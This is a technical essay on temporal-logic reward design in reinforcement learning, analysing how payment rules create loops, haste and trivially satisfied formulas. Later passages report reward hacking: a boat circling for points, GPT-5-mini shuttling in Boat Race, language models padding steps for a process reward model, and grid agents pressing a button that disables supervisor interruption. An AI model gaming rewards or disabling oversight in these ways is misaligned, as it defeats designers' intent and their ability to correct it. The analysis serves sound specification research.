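An agent can profit from a loop only if it can make the formula false and then true again. A persistent formula stays true once it becomes true, so the agent can't do this, even under entry payment. Repeated payment alone doesn't make a loop profitable. The reward (O p : 1), for example, repeats its payment without end, but the agent gains nothing by shuttling.

A profitable loop of this kind requires a recurring formula and a rule under which becoming true earns more than staying true. The designer can build that rule into the formula without noticing. Per-step payment for "p and not Y p" is equivalent to entry payment for p, and an agent that receives 1 for it should shuttle in and out of p. The cycle covered earlier, which earns a once-every-k-steps reward, arises in the same way. The formula for one cup of coffee per order is also recurring, but only a new order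 resets it. A robot can loop there only if it can prompt orders, such as by removing a cup before anyone has drunk from it.

A policy that shuttles back and forth is also optimal with (O p : 1), as is every other policy that reaches p equally fast, and a learner may settle on any of them. If it settles on shuttling, the problem is that the formula does not rule out the loop, rather than that it rewards it. A small penalty per move would be enough to stop it.

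Moskovitz and colleagues give an example in which rewarding repeat visits changes the ranking of two routes. On a grid, one policy reaches the goal slowly and then re-enters it forever, while another takes a short path there and never returns. The slow policy scores higher if every discounted visit counts, but the fast one scores higher if only the first visit does. For example, suppose that β = 0.9, that the slow policy arrives at step 10 and returns every second step, and that the fast one arrives at step 4.

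| Rule, with r = 1 | Slow, returns forever | Fast, visits once |
|---|---|---|
| per-step payment for p | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| first-achievement payment for p | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| per-step payment for O p | 3.49 | 6.56 |

Per-step payment for O p ranks the routes as first-achievement payment does. The ranking changes when the designer leaves out the O.

The same paper tests what happens when an agent values policies by how often they visit a target, although only reaching it quickly matters. The task is a version of Mountain Car, in which a car must swing back and forth in a valley to gain momentum. The agent had to choose, from a set of ready-made policies with different fixed engine powers, the one that would reach a randomly chosen spot soonest. Counting every visit favoured policies that slowed down near the spot and so spent a long time there. The agent overestimated its reward and chose a policy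 that was clearly worse than the best one. With values based only on the first visit, its estimates were almost right and its choices nearly optimal. Because the agent only chose among existing policies, the experiment shows an error in valuation, not that the agent learned to linger, but training on those values would have given it an incentive to do so.

*A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, by Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, studies rewards that shrink by a constant factor with each visit to a place. With a factor of 0, only the first visit earns a reward, and with a factor of 1, every visit earns the full reward. Suppose the factor is 0.5 and an agent with β = 0.9 has just collected a reward of 1. If it stays, it will receive 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a discounted total of 0.82. An agent that wrongly assumes a factor of 1 expects 9 from staying, so it would turn down a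 reward of 5 one step away. An agent that wrongly assumes a factor of 0 expects nothing from staying, so it would leave for a reward of 0.2.

Both mistakes appeared in the paper's experiments, which used a building with four rooms and three reward locations. The reward at each location halved with each visit. Agents with the factor set too high stayed too long in rewarding places, and agents with it set too low left too early. The paper also proves that the value of a policy under such rewards can't be computed step by step from only the immediate reward and the next value, as ordinary values can. The agent must also keep information about how it will revisit each place.

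### Other rewards on the list

O p and the first p stop being equivalent once the list contains a reward that doesn't grow by the same factor. Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate their dollar logic with a list of two formulas, which give the agent 5.2 the first time p holds and 7.3 at every step from the first q onwards. The listed reward for q is about 1.4 times the reward for p, but with β = 0.95, the stream of 7.3s is worth 7.3/0.05 = 146 when it begins, which is 28 times the reward for p.

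Suppose the agent can reach q in 10 steps by the direct route. A detour takes it past p at step 5 but delays q until step 12. After reaching q, the agent can no longer get to p.

| Rule for q | Direct route | Detour past p |
|---|---|---|
| first-achievement payment | 7.3 × 0.95¹⁰ = 4.4 | 5.2 × 0.95⁵ + 7.3 × 0.95¹² = 8.0 |
| per-step payment from the first q | 146 × 0.95¹⁰ = 87.4 | 5.2 × 0.95⁵ + 146 × 0.95¹² = 82.9 |

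If q is rewarded once, the detour nearly doubles the total. If q is rewarded at every step from then on, the agent should ignore p. Even a one-step detour would give a total of 87.1, less than the 87.4 from ignoring p, because each step of delay loses one reward of 7.3 and p is worth less than that.

The agent is right to hurry if q is the opening of a bridge, because each day of delay loses a day's traffic. If q is the delivery of a parcel, the designer probably meant the 7.3 to be comparable with the 5.2.

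Multiplying the 7.3 by 1 − β, as in the automata of Alur and colleagues, gives 0.365 per step. On an endless run, O q is then worth the same as a one-off reward of 7.3, whatever else is on the list. But if someone later raises β from 0.95 to 0.99 without changing the 0.365, the stream of rewards is worth 36.5.

### Runs of fixed length

The derivation also assumed that payments for O p go on forever. In practice, people who train learning agents usually end runs after a set number of steps, so an early p earns more payments than a late one. This gives the agent a reason to hurry that it wouldn't have under first-achievement payment.

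Suppose a run has ten steps, numbered 1 to 10, without discounting. A careful plan reaches p with certainty at step 6. A hasty plan reaches it at step 2 with probability 0.7 and otherwise never. With r = 1, first-achievement payment gives an expected reward of 1 for the careful plan and 0.7 for the hasty one. With (O p : 1), the careful plan earns 1 at each of steps 6 to 10, for a total of 5. The hasty plan earns 1 at each of steps 2 to 10 if it works, for an expected total of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. Under (O p : 1), the agent should therefore accept a 30% risk of never reaching p to start collecting rewards four steps earlier.

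This is premature behaviour only if the designer wanted p to happen and didn't mind when. In that case, rewarding O p at the end of the run is the safest choice. It gives 1 against 0.7 here, and in a run of fixed length it would still not favour speed if rewards were discounted, because the reward arrives at the same step whatever the agent does.

Discounting causes haste too, but it does so equally under first-achievement payment and per-step payment for O p when the run is endless. With β = 0.9, the careful plan is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53 under first-achievement payment and the hasty one 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, so the hasty one wins there as well. The extra haste comes from the cut-off. If the last step is N, the total for (O p : r) is

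r × (βᵀ − βᴺ⁺¹) / (1 − β)

for any run in which p happens in time. Compared with the endless case, a successful run loses the payments that would have come after step N, while a failed run has nothing to lose. The deduction therefore falls on reliable plans more than on unreliable ones.

How much this matters depends on β and N together. In the ten-step example, lengthening the run to 15 steps is enough to make the careful plan score higher again, by 10 to 9.8. But the problem returns in longer tasks. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, and the agent can reach p at step 100 for certain or at step 50 with probability 0.8. With β = 0.999, as in the restraining-bolt experiments, the careful plan scores higher under first-achievement payment, by 0.90 to 0.76, but the hasty plan scores higher under (O p : 1), by about 107 to 87. Multiplying r by 1 − β doesn't help, because it scales both totals by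 the same factor.

The same arithmetic applies to penalties. Adalat and Belardinelli make a safety violation permanent: after it, the monitor outputs a fixed penalty (or zero) for the rest of the run, so a self-driving car that has run a red light can't recover a good total. With a penalty of −1 and ten undiscounted steps, the car loses 10 points if it runs the light at the first step and 1 point if it does so at the last. If the car can gain reward from outside the monitor by breaking the rule, it should obey the rule early in the run and risk breaking it only near the end.

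### Runs that the agent can end

The robot that earns 1 for every warm step shouldn't deliver coffee if the delivery ends the run, and an agent that collects for O p is in the same position. Suppose β = 0.95 and p has already happened, so that (O p : 1) brings the agent 1 at every step. It has just received this step's reward, and it can now end the run in exchange for a final reward paid on the spot. If it carries on, its future payments are worth

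0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/0.05 = 19

The agent should refuse any final reward below 19. With β = 0.99, the threshold is 99. If the formula pays only when p is first achieved, the agent has nothing left to collect for p and should take any final reward above zero.

This matters when p is a milestone on the way to something else. A robot might have to pick up a parcel and then deliver it, with (O pickup : 1) on the list and a reward of 10 for the delivery, which ends the run. The best policy is to pick up the parcel and never deliver it, because O pickup stays true and the robot collects 1 at every step until the run ends.

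Entry payment can have the same effect. In the two-state process with β = 0.95, an agent in s1 under entry payment can expect 6.12 from further shuttling, so it should turn down a final reward of 6. Under per-step payment with (p : 1), the threshold is again 19, as long as the agent can stay in s1.

Scaling the reward by 1 − β reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With (O p : 0.05), the agent still has 0.95 to come after the first payment, so it should refuse a reward of 0.9 that ends the run, even though p was supposed to be worth only 1 in total. Paying the remaining 0.95 when the run ends removes the problem completely. The agent then loses nothing by ending the run, and the rule is again equivalent to first-achievement payment.

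Repeated penalties instead create an incentive to end the run. After a violation, a car that loses 1 at every step can avoid a further loss worth 19 by ending the run. Adalat and Belardinelli intend their rule to cover violations whether or not they end the run. If the penalty is negative and a crash ends the run, the best policy for a car that has run a red light is to crash. A penalty of zero avoids this, but then the car has no reason to do anything in particular after the violation, including driving safely.

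### Counting visits

Haste and refusal to finish both arise because the agent's total reward depends on how long the rewarded condition lasts. Littman and colleagues hold that this is a general limitation of reward functions, because a designer must express what matters as the "discounted expected visit frequency" of states. They give an example in which the designer cares about something else.

An agent must reach a goal, worth 1, without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ traps it in a bad state forever with probability s, and otherwise takes it to the goal through a harmless state. Since a₁ always enters a bad state and a₂ has a chance of avoiding one, a₂ is the right choice for every s below 1.

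Now let the agent lose r at each step in a bad state, with β = 0.8. The bad state or the harmless one comes at step 1 and the goal at step 2, so the values are

a₁: 0.8² − 0.8r = 0.64 − 0.8r

a₂: 0.64 × (1 − s) − s × r × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 0.64 × (1 − s) − 4sr

With s = 0.1, a₂ is better if r is above 0.16, the threshold Littman and colleagues report. With s = 0.3, they find that no penalty works. A larger r then hurts a₂ more than a₁, because a 30% chance of being stuck forever adds up to more discounted bad steps than one certain bad step. In general, no penalty works once s reaches 1 − β. With β = 0.99, that means any slip probability of 1% or more.

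The paper's remedy is to add one bit of memory, so that the agent is penalized only for its first bad state. This applies first-achievement payment to a penalty. By the equivalence, (O bad : −r), which penalizes the agent at every step from the first bad state onwards, should work equally well if the run is endless. The table gives the smallest penalty that makes a₂ the better action.

| Penalty | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
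|---|---|---|---|
| at each step in a bad state | 0.16 | none works | none works |
| at the first bad state only | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| at each step since the first bad state, endless run | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| at each step since the first bad state, run ends at the goal | 0.06 | 0.80 | none works |

On an endless run, O bad works for every slip probability, with thresholds one fifth of those for a single penalty. So the designer's problem in this example is that "bad" is a recurring formula, which the agent can escape with a₁ but not with a₂, rather than that payment is repeated. But if the run ends at the goal, an agent that used a₁ stops receiving the penalty after two steps, and the original problem returns at higher slip probabilities.

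Even the single penalty has to grow with s, and no fixed number is large enough for all environments. The paper's aim was to cover all environments, and the logic that Littman and colleagues propose does so, though more harshly than the memory bit suggests. The formula "no bad state until the goal" fails permanently at the first bad state, and the agent receives its reward of 1 only if the formula succeeds. Action a₁ then has zero value, while a₂ has positive value for every s below 1. (The paper names a₁ as the resulting choice, but its own example requires a₂.) In past-time form, the agent receives the reward for reaching the goal with "H not bad" still true.

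As with other rewards that depend on H, a single lapse removes the incentive, so a robot that has scuffed one wall gets no reward for finishing the job. Sometimes the designer should also want to count visits. If the bad state is a fire, one step of it is better than a 30% chance of a fire that never goes out, and the per-step penalty leads to the right choice where the formula "no bad state until the goal" doesn't. The limitation that Littman and colleagues describe applies to a reward that depends only on the present state, but adding a tracker state lets the designer choose which visits count.

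The table below shows the results for a reward of 1. The ten-step column applies if the agent can keep p true once it has reached it. After reaching p, an agent with β = 0.95 should refuse to end the run if the final reward is below the value in the last column.

| Rule | One formula, endless run | Worth beside one-off rewards | Ten steps: sure p at step 6, or 70% chance at step 2 | Refuses to end the run for less than |
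|---|---|---|---|---|
| first-achievement payment for p | reach p fast, then anything | 1 at the first p | sure plan, 1 to 0.7 | 0 |
| per-step payment for O p | reach p fast, then anything | 1/(1 − β) at the first p | hasty plan, 6.3 to 5 | 19 |
| per-step payment for p | reach p fast and stay | up to 1/(1 − β), if p lasts | hasty plan, 6.3 to 5 | 19, if p lasts |
| entry payment for p | leave p and return, repeatedly | 1 for each return | depends on how fast the agent can return | 6.12 in the two-state process |
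| end-of-run payment for O p | with a stop action, reach p fast and stop | 1 when the run ends | sure plan, 1 to 0.7 | 0 |

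## Histories that satisfy a formula trivially

A guard robot rewarded by (H G : r), where G means that the gate is shut, earns r in the first state of the run, before it has chosen an action. If nobody comes near the gate all night, the robot keeps earning r while it stands there. Such a history satisfies the formula trivially, meaning that the formula is true although nothing the designer cared about has happened.

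Whether this is harmful depends on the payment rule. Under first-achievement payment, the robot collects r at step 0 and can never earn anything for the gate again. Under entry payment, it earns nothing because H G never turns from false to true. Under end-of-run payment, it can collect r by stopping at once, as described earlier. Under per-step payment, the r at step 0 is harmless because every policy receives it.

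### Rules with a trigger

Trivial truth causes more trouble in formulas of the form "whenever A happens, B follows", which are true as long as A hasn't happened. Brafman and colleagues (2017) reward a robot for closing every door immediately after opening it. When the robot opens a door, the history doesn't yet include the next step, in which it closes the door, so the formula is false and the robot misses the reward r. One step later the door is shut and the formula is true again. A robot therefore misses r ten times if it opens and properly closes ten doors, but never misses it if it leaves every door unopened.

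If a door stays open for one step too long, the formula becomes false for good. Suppose β = 0.9 and a door jams 5% of the time. By opening it, the robot loses r now and has a 5% chance of losing all later rewards, which are worth 9r. The expected loss is 1.45r, so the robot should turn down any errand through that door worth less than 1.45r.

A past-time formula can remove most of this loss. Under "H (not Y open or close)", the robot also earns r at the opening step, so it loses only the 0.45r for the risk of a jam. The penalty (Y open and not close : −r) removes more of the loss. A robot that closes its doors promptly then gets 0, the same as one that never opens any, and a jam reduces its reward by r once.

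### The coffee robot

The same paper's past-time formula for eventually serving every coffee request is "not (no coffee S (request and no coffee))", which means that no request is pending.

Suppose somebody asks for coffee every eight steps. The robot earns nothing for the three steps while the request is pending. It delivers the coffee at the next step and earns r then and at each of the following four steps, when no request is pending. Over a long run, ignoring discounting, it averages 5/8 of r per step. If it could keep people from asking, say by hiding the order button, it would earn r at every step. The robot therefore has more reason to prevent requests than to serve them quickly.

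Rewarding the robot only on delivery gives it an incentive to provoke requests rather than prevent them. This is equivalent to rewarding it each time the same formula becomes true, since the formula turns false when a request comes in and true again when the coffee is delivered. The robot averages r/8 per step for ordinary service and nothing if it prevents requests. If it can provoke a new request right after each delivery, it delivers every four steps and averages r/4 per step.

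| What the robot does | Per-step payment | Entry payment |
|---|---|---|
| serves each request | 5r/8 | r/8 |
| prevents all requests | r | 0 |
| provokes a request after each delivery | r/4 | r/4 |
| ignores the first request | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the reward with a penalty of r for each step with a pending request doesn't change the best policy, so the robot still hides the button. Earning r whenever no request is pending is the same as earning r at every step and losing r at each step with a pending request. On an endless run, the first part is a constant that the robot can't influence. Adding "and O request" to the formula, so that rewards begin only after somebody has asked once, also changes little, because the best policy is then to serve one request as early as possible and prevent the rest.

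The designer could also combine the two rules, giving a reward of r for each step without a pending request and a bonus of b for each delivery. The average reward per step is then (5r + b)/8 for ordinary service, r for preventing requests and (r + b)/4 for provoking them. With b = 3r, all three equal r, so the robot gains nothing by preventing or provoking requests. But this balance depends on the robot's speed. If it learns to deliver after two pending steps instead of three, each request brings it a net gain of r, and it should start provoking requests. Keeping the order button out of the robot's reach seems better than tuning the bonus.

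### When doing nothing is right

Defenders of these formulas can reply that for a safety rule, inaction is often exactly what the designer wants. Brafman and colleagues also reward a robot for obtaining permission before it enters a restricted area. A robot that never goes near the area earns r at every step, and its owner has no complaint. (Their formula pushes the robot in this direction more than the English version does. Each permission covers one step inside, so a second consecutive step without a new permission makes the formula false for good.)

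The defence holds if the owner wouldn't mind the trigger never occurring. For example, nobody needs the robot to enter a restricted area for its own sake. A coffee request is different because the person at the hidden button still wants coffee.

When an agent can satisfy a rule by doing nothing, another part of the reward has to make it do the task. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, tested agents in a small grid world where pressing a button disables the supervisor's ability to interrupt them. Agents that learned from the task's own reward pressed it in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents rewarded for satisfying "eventually reach the goal, and never press the button" did not press it in any of their 50 runs. An agent can satisfy the second clause by doing nothing, as intended, but the first requires it to move. These agents satisfied the whole formula half the time, the most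 that this environment allows.

In other tasks, an idle agent soon breaks the rule. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues express the usual reward for balancing a pole on a cart as 1 for every step with no failure so far. That condition is an H formula and is true from the first state, but the pole falls over if the agent does nothing, so nearly all of the reward depends on the agent keeping it balanced.

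### Paying less for trivial truth

The same paper proposes monitoring rewards, which distinguish four cases for a formula on a partial history: temporarily true (true now, though a later event could make it false), temporarily false, permanently true and permanently false. The designer assigns a number to each case, and at every step the agent receives the number for the current case.

For the formula "never p, or eventually q", De Giacomo and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 while the formula is temporarily true, −1 while it is temporarily false and 10 once it is permanently true. An agent therefore receives 1 per step before p or q has occurred, and 10 per step from the first q onwards.

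This can backfire if q is only possible after p. Suppose p means that a vase breaks and q means that the robot glues it back together. With β = 0.9, leaving the vase alone forever is worth 10, while breaking it now and gluing it at the next step is worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. Leaving the vase alone is better only if the payment for permanent truth is below about 1.22. As with the coffee deliveries, the robot creates the event because the designer chose to pay more for real success than for an uneventful run.

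The scheme doesn't help with the coffee formula. Somebody can always ask again, so the formula is never permanently true. The scheme therefore puts an office where the robot has served everyone in the same case as one where nobody has ever asked.

### Vacuity checking

People who verify hardware and software face a similar problem. They may prove that a design satisfies "every request is eventually granted" when no request can occur in that design. Vacuity checking, which goes back to work by Beer and colleagues and by Kupferman and Vardi, detects such cases. The checker replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part doesn't affect whether the design satisfies it.

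For the coffee formula, the checker replaces "coffee" with "false", which simplifies the formula to "not O request". A history without requests satisfies both this stricter version and the original, so the checker flags it as vacuous. A history in which someone requested coffee and got it satisfies only the original, so the checker doesn't flag it.

But "not O request" stays false for the rest of the run after a single request. A robot that serves one coffee and then hides the button will pass the check at every later step. To catch this, the designer would have to compare the number of requests per day before and after the robot arrived.

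The check also misses H G. Replacing G with "false" gives a formula that no history satisfies, so G always appears to matter, even if nobody has touched the gate. Bacchiani treats such parts as sanity checks and doesn't count them as evidence. (Nor does it help to check that a dollar formula is reward-normal, since the one for "G has always been true" is.)

### Trained agents that avoided the trigger

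Bacchiani applies vacuity checking to the policies of trained agents. The vacuity score of a part of the formula is the share of successful runs in which that part did not affect whether the formula was satisfied. In one test, an agent had to cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. The formula also required that if the agent ever visited a cell called "act", it later visited one called "reset". There were two equally short routes, one that avoided "act" and one that passed through "act" and then "reset".

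Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards: the task's own reward, end-of-run payment for the formula, and end-of-run payment with a potential added. The lake in this test was deterministic, so each successful policy either always avoided "act" or never did. Working back from the reported averages gives these counts:

| Reward | Successful policies that avoided "act" |
|---|---|
| end-of-run payment | 44 of 50 |
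| task reward only | 28 of 49 |
| end-of-run payment with a potential | 24 of 50 |

These agents had no incentive to avoid "act", since both routes earn the full reward and a potential doesn't change which policies are best. The differences show which of several equally good policies the learners found. Rewarding "every act is followed by a reset" at each step would add an incentive, because an agent on the second route misses r at every step between the two cells. Bacchiani didn't test that rule.

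In a taxi task, a taxi that entered a maintenance-warning situation had to return to a certain place. All the trained taxis avoided the warning, whichever reward they had learned from, so the tests don't show whether they would have returned. In a water tank task, the controller had to stay in the new mode for a while after opening or closing a valve. It can't keep the water level within bounds without switching modes, so the rule did apply in the successful runs.

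Bacchiani advises adding test scenarios that force the trigger. For the coffee robot, someone could order at set times, by a route the robot can't block. A trained policy that has always avoided the trigger gives no evidence of what the agent will do when the trigger occurs.

A designer might also weaken the suspect part of the formula, retrain the agent and see whether its behaviour changes. Bacchiani proves that this experiment often can't show whether that part matters. If some policy satisfies the original formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both. Any difference between the two trained agents may then come from how the learner chose between equally good policies. Bacchiani screened 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications for obvious obstacles to this experiment, and only 631 had none. The screening involved no trained agents, so it doesn't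 show how many formulas are vacuous.

Retraining does give a clear answer when two objectives exclude each other. In a further test on the lake, one formula required a visit to "act" and another forbade it. All 50 agents in each group learned to satisfy their formula.

### Testing on short histories

Some undeserved rewards come from mistakes in the formula. A designer can find these before training by working out the rewards for a few short histories. The appendix of the 2017 paper by Brafman and colleagues is good practice material because it translates twelve behaviours into several logics, and all versions of a behaviour should reward the same steps.

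The table below compares three of these versions as printed: the past-time formula, the dollar formula, and a formula with future operators that Brafman and colleagues evaluate on each partial history. A dash marks a step where neither C nor G is true.

| Behaviour | Test history | Past-time version | Dollar version | Future version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the first G | –, G, G | steps 1 and 2 | step 1 | step 1 |
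| any G after C | C, –, G | never | step 2 | step 2 |
| G within one step of a state without G | –, –, – | never | never | step 2 |
| C until G | C, C and G, C and G | steps 1 and 2 | step 1 | steps 1 and 2 |
| C until G | G | never | step 0 | step 0 |

For "only the first G", the error is the H in place of O described earlier. The past-time version of "any G after C" lacks an O: it is "G and Y C", which requires the command at the immediately preceding step. (The versions for rewarding G at most once every k steps differ too, including at the start of a run.)

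In the third row, the future version is satisfied trivially. It requires a state without G such that, if the next step is the last one so far, G holds at that next step. Once the history grows past that step, the step is no longer the last one, so the condition holds automatically. The agent then earns r from step 2 onwards without ever achieving G.

The future version of the formula for rewarding only the first G within k steps of a command has a similar error, with worse consequences. Suppose k = 1 and the only command comes at step 0. The formula requires that step 1 is the last step if and only if G holds there. A robot that obeys at step 1 earns r once, worth 0.9r at β = 0.9. If it ignores the command, G is false at step 1. From step 2 onwards, step 1 is also no longer the last step, so the formula is true at every step and the robot earns rewards worth 8.1r.

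The disagreement over "C until G" is partly a matter of interpretation. The past-time version, "G and Y H C", gives the agent r at every step where G holds, provided C has held at all earlier steps. The dollar version rewards only the first G, which seems closer to the English. Thiébaux and colleagues, who wrote the dollar version, describe the behaviour as holding one condition until the other occurs. Its past-time form is "G and not Y O (G or not C)".

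This version also has a trivial case, shown in the last row. If G is true at the start, the agent earns r without having held C for any steps. A designer who wants to require at least one step of C can add "and Y C".

The main text of the 2017 paper gives a regular expression for the same behaviour and presents it as easier to understand than the dollar formula, but it puts the two letters in the wrong order. The appendix has them in the right order. Under the main text's version, on the history C, G, the agent would earn r at step 0, where only C is true, and nothing at step 1.

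Checking short histories can also reveal a missing penalty. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a taxi task in which each illegal pick-up or drop-off should carry a penalty of 10. In their monitoring reward, the −10 applies when "eventually a bad action" is temporarily true. But one bad action makes this formula permanently true, and the reward for that case is 0, so the taxi is never penalized. Moving the −10 to the permanent case would penalize the taxi at every step after its first bad action. The plain reward formula (bad action : −10) does what the task requires.

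All of these errors appear within four steps. With two conditions, there are only 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 histories of up to three steps, so a short script can evaluate them all. For longer formulas, *Using ppLTLTT to work with pure-past LTL subformulas*, a tutorial for the automata library Spot, describes a program that turns a past-time formula into an automaton whose arrows show whether the formula is true. The automaton for "a S b" has two states. A designer can run the automata for two versions of a formula side by side and search for the shortest history on which they give different results.

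All the published versions of "G has always been true" reward the one-step history in which the gate is shut and the robot hasn't moved. The designer still has to decide whether that history should earn r, because a reward can be undeserved even when every version gives it.

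## What trained agents do when reward can be collected again

A planner that computes the best policy will find a rewarding loop whenever one exists. A learner learns only from what it has tried, so it can miss the loop or find one that the designer never thought of. The best-known cases come from agents whose rewards had nothing to do with temporal logic. The designer rewarded an event that could happen again, and the agent made it happen repeatedly. This amounts to giving reward each time a recurring formula becomes true.

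### A bicycle and two boats

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They added a shaping reward that seemed reasonable, but the agent rode in a loop, collecting it repeatedly instead of heading for the goal. If the shaping reward had been based on a potential, the agent would have lost as much reward as it gained on each loop.

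OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that an agent trained on the score would learn to race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. No boat can score that much by completing the course normally, so the agent earned more reward by circling than it could have by finishing.

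DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description fits only if there was a separate reward for finishing, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention one. If the points were the whole reward, turning them into a potential would have made everything the boat could do worthless, including the loop, so it would still have had no reason to finish.

Rewarding only the first hit on each target ("hit and not Y O hit") would have made the boat leave the lagoon after three hits and go wherever the remaining targets were, which may or may not have led it to the finishing line. OpenAI proposed different fixes: learning from human demonstrations, having people evaluate the agent's runs, and inferring from many similar games what a racing game is usually about. It reported no results for any of them and warned that the last could go wrong. An agent that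 has learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road may assume that leaving the road never matters much.

A smaller game like this one, Boat Race, is part of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017. The boat moves round a ring of cells and earns reward for stepping onto cells marked with arrows. A hidden score measures whether it completes laps, as the designer intended. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had four language models play a text version in episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain what earns reward. One model, GPT-5-mini, began repeatedly stepping onto an arrow and straight back off it. In the published example, the loop starts after step 36. At steps 39 and 40, the model writes in its reasoning that it has been going back and forth, but it continues.

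GPT-5-mini's looping looks just like the shuttling between s0 and s1 that is optimal in the two-state process when reward is given on entry. But it is weak evidence that agents exploit such rewards, because GPT-5-mini had not been trained on this reward and a model that was simply lost could produce the same pattern. Its observed reward was also not especially high, averaging 9.43, compared with 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. These averages cover whole episodes, including whatever the boat did before it began to loop, so they don't show how much reward the loop itself yields per step.

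Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the models failed because they didn't know the task. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told. The paper concludes that the prompt isn't the main reason for the gap between the two models, but this is hard to reconcile with the scores, since one sentence about the goal closed more than half of the gap.

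In the same paper, Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in several of the gridworlds, including Boat Race. Training raised the observed reward, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. Their explanation is that the models start out competent enough to find a behaviour that gets reward, and settle on it before trying anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve this. If they are right, it isn't enough for a designer to prove that the intended behaviour gets more reward than the loop, because a learner that finds the loop first may keep repeating it.

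### Language models that add steps

A language model usually writes out its reasoning in steps when it solves a mathematics problem. A second model, called a process reward model, can score each step as it appears. The score depends on the question and everything written so far, so it is a reward for a history. But a neural network produces the score, and no formula specifies which histories should get a high one. If the trainer adds up the scores, the model being trained receives a reward for each step and also controls how many steps it writes.

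In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the MATH problem set. They rewarded correct final answers and added the scores for each step to the reward. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. One solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps, each a single word or emoji, scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole solution earned 146.42.

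In these experiments a correct answer earned a reward of 5. At 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps earn slightly more than that, ignoring discounting and the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The process reward model did give the padding low scores, but they were positive, so each empty step still added to the total.

The way Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model may have contributed. To label a step, they had another model continue the solution from that point eight times and counted the step as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing will often pass this test, because it leaves the solution as easy to complete as before.

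The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on MATH when it always picks the most probable next word and when it samples at random.

| Training reward | Most probable | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| correct answer + sum of step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| correct answer + clipped scores | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| correct answer + differences | 30.68 | 27.96 |
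| correct answer + clipping and differences | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The third row gives the results after the first of five rounds of training, because the model got much worse later on.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step can still leave a padded solution with more reward than the correct one. Gao and colleagues found this using artificial solutions, which they made by taking a correct solution and repeating a step or adding nonsense at the end. With a penalty of 0.2, adding the emoji lowers the total reward, but each repetition of a step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.7. A penalty large enough to stop the repetition would also make the net reward negative for almost every useful step.

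The first repair that worked, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

clipped reward = min(score − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 earns 0 and an emoji that scores 0.13 loses 0.77. Since no step can earn a positive reward, padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its total. The drawback, as with other rewards that consist only of penalties, is that short solutions are the safest. Only the reward for a correct answer encourages the model to write any steps.

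The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets nothing. Suppose the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, for a total of 0.9. If the model inserts an emoji with a score of 0.13 before the last step, the rewards become 0.1, 0.2, 0.47 and 0.13. The total is still 0.9 because every score except the first step's cancels out.

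This only partly resembles a potential. The model writes the first step itself, so it can influence the score that is left over. The timing also differs, because Delta deducts a step's score from the payment for the step before. The learning algorithm credits a step only with payments from that step on, so it leaves out this earlier deduction and credits each step with its own full score. An agent that maximised the total reward would ignore the scores of all steps but the first, so Delta's guidance comes from how the learner assigns credit, not from the total reward.

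Both repairs prevented the collapse, but it is less clear whether the step scores are then worth having. Using Clip and Delta together scored 0.86 percentage points higher than rewarding only correct answers in the first column, and 1.15 points higher in the second. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, lists both as ways to prevent gaming through repetition, although it describes Delta as a bound on the change between adjacent steps. Delta actually rewards the change itself without limiting it, which bounds the total reward.

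### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. They keep the step scores but value a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero. (In training they use a softened version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores.)

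The paper's main example is a wrong solution with nine steps. The model plans in the first three steps, then carries out the plan and makes mistakes in the other six. The process reward model can give negative scores. The scores below follow from the credits that the paper reports for the sum, and the last row applies the strict minimum.

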